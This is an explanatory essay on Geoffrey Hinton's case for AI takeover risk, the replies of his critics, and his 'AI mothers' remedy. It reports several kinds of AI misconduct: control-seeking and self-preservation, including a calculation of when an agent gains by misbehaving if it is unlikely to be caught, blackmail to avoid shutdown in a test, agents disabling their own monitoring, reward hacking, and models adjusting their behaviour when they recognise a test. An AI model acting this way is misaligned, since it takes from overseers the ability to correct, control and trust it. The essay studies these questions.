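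The early end of his range looks far more plausible than it did in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR put this at about an hour for the best models, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years. However, the tasks are mostly software, and the models still fail half the time on tasks of this length.

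AI has already solved open problems in mathematics that people had tried and failed to solve. But Hinton's forecast was about intelligence in general, and in 2024 he said that AI was worst at physical manipulation.

The mechanisms Hinton named explain part of this progress. Developers still train these models with backpropagation and spread the work over many copies that pool their gradients. Another important source of progress is training data that models generate themselves. Hinton's Cambridge abstract doesn't mention this, but he later explained it to Mounk. A chess program plays against itself and adjusts its weights when a move it rated highly keeps losing. Similarly, a model can make a mathematical conjecture and then try to prove it. Labs now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Weight sharing helps with this too, since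 thousands of copies can attempt different problems and pool the results.

Another, simpler benefit of copying a model is that the copies can work on thousands of problems at the same time, even if they don't share what they learn. To do the same with people, a university would have to train thousands of mathematicians individually.

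## Why Hinton was alarmed, and the replies

Hinton's abstract ends with the prediction that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people. It gives no reason to fear this. Greater ability isn't dangerous in itself. Chess programs have been better than every human player for decades, and they have harmed nobody. To get from intelligence to danger, Hinton needs further premises:

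1. People will give AI systems goals and let them choose their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal.
2. Getting more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it.
3. A system much more intelligent than people could manipulate them into giving it control, or into leaving it switched on.
4. Less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones.

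Hinton made the first two points in the Cambridge lecture. He said that a superintelligent system would probably try to gain control, because it would create subgoals, and having control would help it achieve its goals. His clearest statements of the other two points come from interviews.

He also told the Cambridge audience that Roger Grosse's work had convinced him that the risks were serious. But Grosse told Lambert that when Hinton emailed him in February, he wrote of "a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years", so Grosse probably strengthened a fear that Hinton already had. Grosse himself was more cautious. He thought that people could no longer dismiss the risks out of hand, and that those who did needed to give a more precise argument for why the systems were safe.

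### Control as a subgoal

An AI agent, a system that acts in the world instead of only answering questions, needs subgoals to be of much use. Hinton illustrated the idea of a subgoal to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, with the example of someone who wants to go to America and first has to get to an airport. One of an agent's subgoals will be to stay in existence, since it can't achieve anything once it no longer exists.

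Control works in the same way. An agent whose job is to keep a company's website running for a year would benefit from spare servers, the administrator's password and a way to stop people from switching it off. It could want all of these without disliking anyone or valuing power for its own sake.

"Almost any goal" is too strong, though, because seeking control can backfire. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of finishing its task by ordinary means. Gaining control would raise this to 99%, but people will switch the agent off if they catch it trying.

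- With a 10% chance of getting caught, its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.99 = 89%, so it does better by behaving.
- With a 1% chance of getting caught, its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98%, so it does better by seeking control.

The two options are equal when the chance of getting caught is about 4%. An agent that cared only about its task might therefore behave well while weak, and stop once it was capable enough to avoid getting caught. The argument matters much less for a small task such as booking a flight, where ordinary means nearly always work and control adds almost nothing. It is strongest for long, ambitious tasks, the ones developers most want agents to do.

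Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, relays another of Hinton's arguments, which doesn't require an agent to work any of this out. If several superintelligent systems compete, those that seize control will have the advantage. Even if most of them didn't seek power, the few that did could end up with most of it.

### Manipulation and the record of history

According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton told the EmTech audience that AI would learn to manipulate people from every novel and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He said a system that couldn't act directly could get people to act for it, and gave the example of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which Donald Trump did not join in person.

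He later used the same example against the idea of a kill switch. If a much more intelligent system can talk to the person in charge of the switch, he told Zhao, it will explain that the electricity would fail and the world would starve. That may be true. Once a country runs its power and food supply on AI, switching it off would be a disaster, so the system would not need to manipulate anyone. Hinton made this simpler argument to Lambert in 2023, when he said that people would have become "completely dependent" on the machine.

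In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a more political account of manipulation. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his argument that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. On this account, the system only has to stop people from acting together, which doesn't require persuading everyone.

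Hinton relies on history for the fourth premise. He reminded Lambert that the Neanderthals began to die out when a slightly better form of intelligence came along. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him challenging a podcast audience to name one case of a dumber thing controlling a smarter one. This history is a reason for worry, but a weak guide to the probability. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and nobody has any experience of a species that designed its own successor. The creatures in Hinton's examples all evolved separately from the ones they displaced, whereas developers decide what an AI system is trained to do.

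Even if all four premises are true, disaster doesn't necessarily follow, because a system in control might treat people well. Elon Musk told Hinton that AI would keep humans around out of curiosity, because a universe with people is more interesting. Hinton was less hopeful at EmTech, where he suggested that AI might keep people for a while to run the power stations. His argument also needs the assumption that the system won't care enough about people, and his later remedy is meant to make that assumption false.

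### Misuse

People can also deliberately use AI to do harm, even if the premises about control are false. Hinton warned at EmTech that the world contains "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". He has since also warned of surveillance, cyberattacks, fake videos and new viruses. He told Zhao that many of these dangers are more urgent than a takeover, but that people understood the takeover risk least.

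Hinton thinks the two kinds of danger differ in how governments will approach them. Governments want to use autonomous weapons and fake videos against one another, so he doesn't expect them to cooperate on limiting these. But no government wants to lose control to a machine, and he had already said at EmTech that everyone is "in the same boat" on that risk. He also said at EmTech that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made it unrealistic to expect anyone to stop developing AI. A government may want to avoid a takeover and still accept a greater risk of one to stay ahead of its rivals.

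### The replies

Yann LeCun disputed Hinton's starting point. In April 2023 he wrote that researchers were still "missing something big", since babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems don't. Hinton told Lambert that their disagreement was about whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and that he believed it does. He didn't accept that a system has to act on the world to understand it, because that would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes.

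Hinton later moved closer to LeCun's view, telling Zhao that systems learn about space and objects much more efficiently if they can see and handle things. But he still thought words alone could be enough in principle, and pointed out that a language model trained only on lists of moves in a game will in effect build a model of the board. LeCun, for his part, has "no doubt" that superhuman AI will exist one day. If he is right about what is missing, people have more time, but they will still have to deal with the danger.

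LeCun argues that developers can write an objective that keeps a superhuman system from behaving badly, and he called a takeover "preventable rather easily". If the objective did rule out seizing control, the system would have no reason to try, and the second premise would be false.

Yoshua Bengio replied, in Lambert's article, that it is very hard to write an objective that does exactly what its author wants, because learning systems find loopholes. Suppose a company rewards a system for every customer complaint it closes. The system can raise its score by closing complaints it hasn't solved. If the company then penalizes the system when customers complain again, the system can make the complaints form harder to find.

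Engineers could go on repairing such faults for years, as they do with other technologies, so LeCun's confidence is reasonable for systems that people can still correct. It is much less reasonable for a system that might use a loophole to prevent the next repair. Bengio's point doesn't establish that a loophole will lead to a takeover, since most loopholes lead to something closer to the complaints form. LeCun and Bengio disagree mainly about whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure.

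Bengio's worry has lasted. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano's concern in Toronto was much the same: training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

Hinton makes a different objection to LeCun's plan, that people don't agree on values. He told Zhao that asking AI to align with everyone's values is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. This is a real difficulty for questions such as when bombing a city is justified. But preventing an AI takeover doesn't require agreement on those questions, and Hinton says that governments agree about takeover.

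David Barber, who directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at University College London, rejected the first premise, telling Lambert, "We don't give these systems the agency they would need". That was a fair description of most chatbots in June 2023. Bengio feared that autonomy was "just a layer" that someone could add later, and developers have since added it. By the end of 2025 Hinton was talking about agents that spend money with their owner's credit card. Developers still choose how much access to give an agent, so Barber's remark is now more useful as advice.

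The investor Marc Andreessen went further than Barber and denied that AI could have goals at all. He wrote that "it's not alive" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Bengio replied, "I wish". A chess program isn't alive either, but it will defend its king against anything its opponent tries. Unlike a toaster, it chooses between actions according to their likely results, and Hinton's argument requires only that AI can do the same.

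Andreessen's criticism does apply to some of Hinton's language. Lambert noticed that Hinton talked about AI models as if they were people, and suggested that he was attributing motives to them that nobody knew they had. Hinton agreed that the motives of existing systems were unknown, "in so far as they have motives at all", in Lambert's words. Hinton was predicting what future systems would do to pursue the goals people set them.

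### Evidence from AI systems

In 2023 the claim about subgoals was mostly theory, but Hinton now has experiments to cite. He told Zhao about a test in which a model decided to blackmail an engineer after reading emails suggesting that the engineer might switch it off and was having an affair. Hinton called this spontaneous, and nobody had told the model to do it. But the engineer and the emails were fictional, and the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways of avoiding shutdown. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* objects that people who talk about AI blackmail are mistaking text for evidence of a mind. That objection matters less if the model can send emails, since the engineer would receive the threat whether or not a mind lay behind it.

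In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards, so a model that understands this could try to influence what it becomes. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

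OpenAI also disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its agents misbehaved. In two of them, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

These cases support a mild version of Hinton's second premise. Models already sometimes protect their goals or weaken human oversight without being asked. None of the cases is close to a takeover as Christiano defines it (Wells 2026, in *Driverless*), in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. GLM-5.3 was apparently trying to serve its developers, and OpenAI's agents may have been removing an obstacle to an ordinary task.

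People discovered these cases, but that is only partly reassuring. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. As the earlier calculation suggests, an agent has most reason to misbehave when it expects nobody to notice, and tests are least likely to find those cases.

### Could a chatbot have subjective experience?

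Hinton also used the lecture to argue that a chatbot could have subjective experience. *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence* describes his example of someone who takes LSD and sees little pink elephants. Hinton rejects the common view that the elephants exist in a private theatre inside the mind. On his account, the person is explaining how their perception has gone wrong, by saying that if it were working properly, there would be pink elephants in the room.

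He then imagined a chatbot with a camera. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot misjudges an object's position. When it learns about the prism, it might say that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. In Hinton's view, it would be using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

Cybernetic Forests replies that describing a change of state is different from experiencing one. If a bicycle with automatic gears displayed the message "I thought I was on flat terrain", nobody would conclude that it had felt anything. Hinton's account also leaves out experiences that involve no mistake. Someone with toothache isn't reporting faulty perception, and the hard question is why the toothache feels like anything. Even if Hinton is right that there is no inner theatre, he hasn't shown that a chatbot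 feels anything.

The argument about danger doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A chess program can trap a queen without feeling anything, and Grosse told Lambert that it is "irrelevant" whether powerful systems are conscious. Hinton raises the subject for a different reason. The abstract in MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings* connects it with why the public isn't more frightened. He thinks people feel safe because they believe humans have something special that machines will never have.

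### From no remedy to "AI mothers"

In the spring of 2023 Hinton had no remedy. He told his audience at King's that he didn't know "which way to run", and said at EmTech that he wished he had a simple solution. In the Cambridge lecture he asked companies to put about as much effort into making AI safe as into developing it. This was a sensible request given his uncertainty, but it left open what safety researchers should try to build.

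A few days later he tentatively suggested to Lambert that, since AI systems still need people to operate them, the solution might be to "keep it so that it can't do without us". This dependence seems unlikely to last, because companies have strong incentives to automate the power stations and data centres too, and each step would make AI less dependent on people.

Another possibility, based on Hinton's comparison of digital and mortal machines, is to build advanced AI only on hardware whose knowledge nobody can copy. But developers would then have to give up weight sharing, which Hinton considers one of the main strengths of digital models.

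By 2024 Hinton wanted governments to force companies to spend more on safety, as he told Nicholas Thompson in the keynote interview that dig.watch transcribed. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he called for international research institutes devoted to making AI benevolent. He later told Zhao that rival countries could take part by having each institute test its methods on its own country's best model, then share the methods that worked without revealing how the model was built. This plan depends on his belief that making AI benevolent is largely a separate problem from making it intelligent.

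The best-known proposal, also from 2025, is Hinton's call for developers to build "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". TechCentral.ie (2026) traces it to a technology conference in Las Vegas, where he said that superintelligent AI could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old with sweets. The one exception he had found to his rule about intelligence and control was that a baby controls its mother, because evolution has made her care about it and find its crying unbearable.

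With this proposal Hinton stopped trying to keep people in charge. He told Zhao that a much more intelligent AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so developers have to make it not want to. The AI might be able to rewrite its own code, but it wouldn't choose to remove its concern for people, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to switch off their maternal instincts. If one AI mother went rogue, others would have to restrain it.

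The claim about rewriting code is more plausible than it sounds. An agent that cares about a goal has a reason to keep caring about it, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops. But the same tendency worried Apollo in GLM-5.3, and it protects bad goals as well as good ones. Developers would therefore have to get the maternal instinct right before the system could resist correction. Bengio's loopholes make that difficult, since a system rewarded for keeping people safe and content might keep them sedated.

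The comparison with babies also concedes a great deal of control. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but she decides where they live and what happens next. People who accepted Hinton's proposal would be giving up such decisions about their future in the hope of good treatment. He admits that the heads of technology companies won't like this, and other people would object too.

Hinton kept to the idea in 2026. In January he lectured at Queen's University in Ontario on how people could live with superintelligent AI, and in February he warned on Canadian radio that humanity risked extinction unless AI developed maternal instincts. In New York in late May he gave a reason to think there might be little time. He argued that a language model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief, and then learn from the inconsistency, so models could become "hugely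 smarter without a lot more data" (Fortune, 2026).

From 9 to 11 November, Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, an annual AI safety series in Toronto, with Christiano as the speaker. Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Field, Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.
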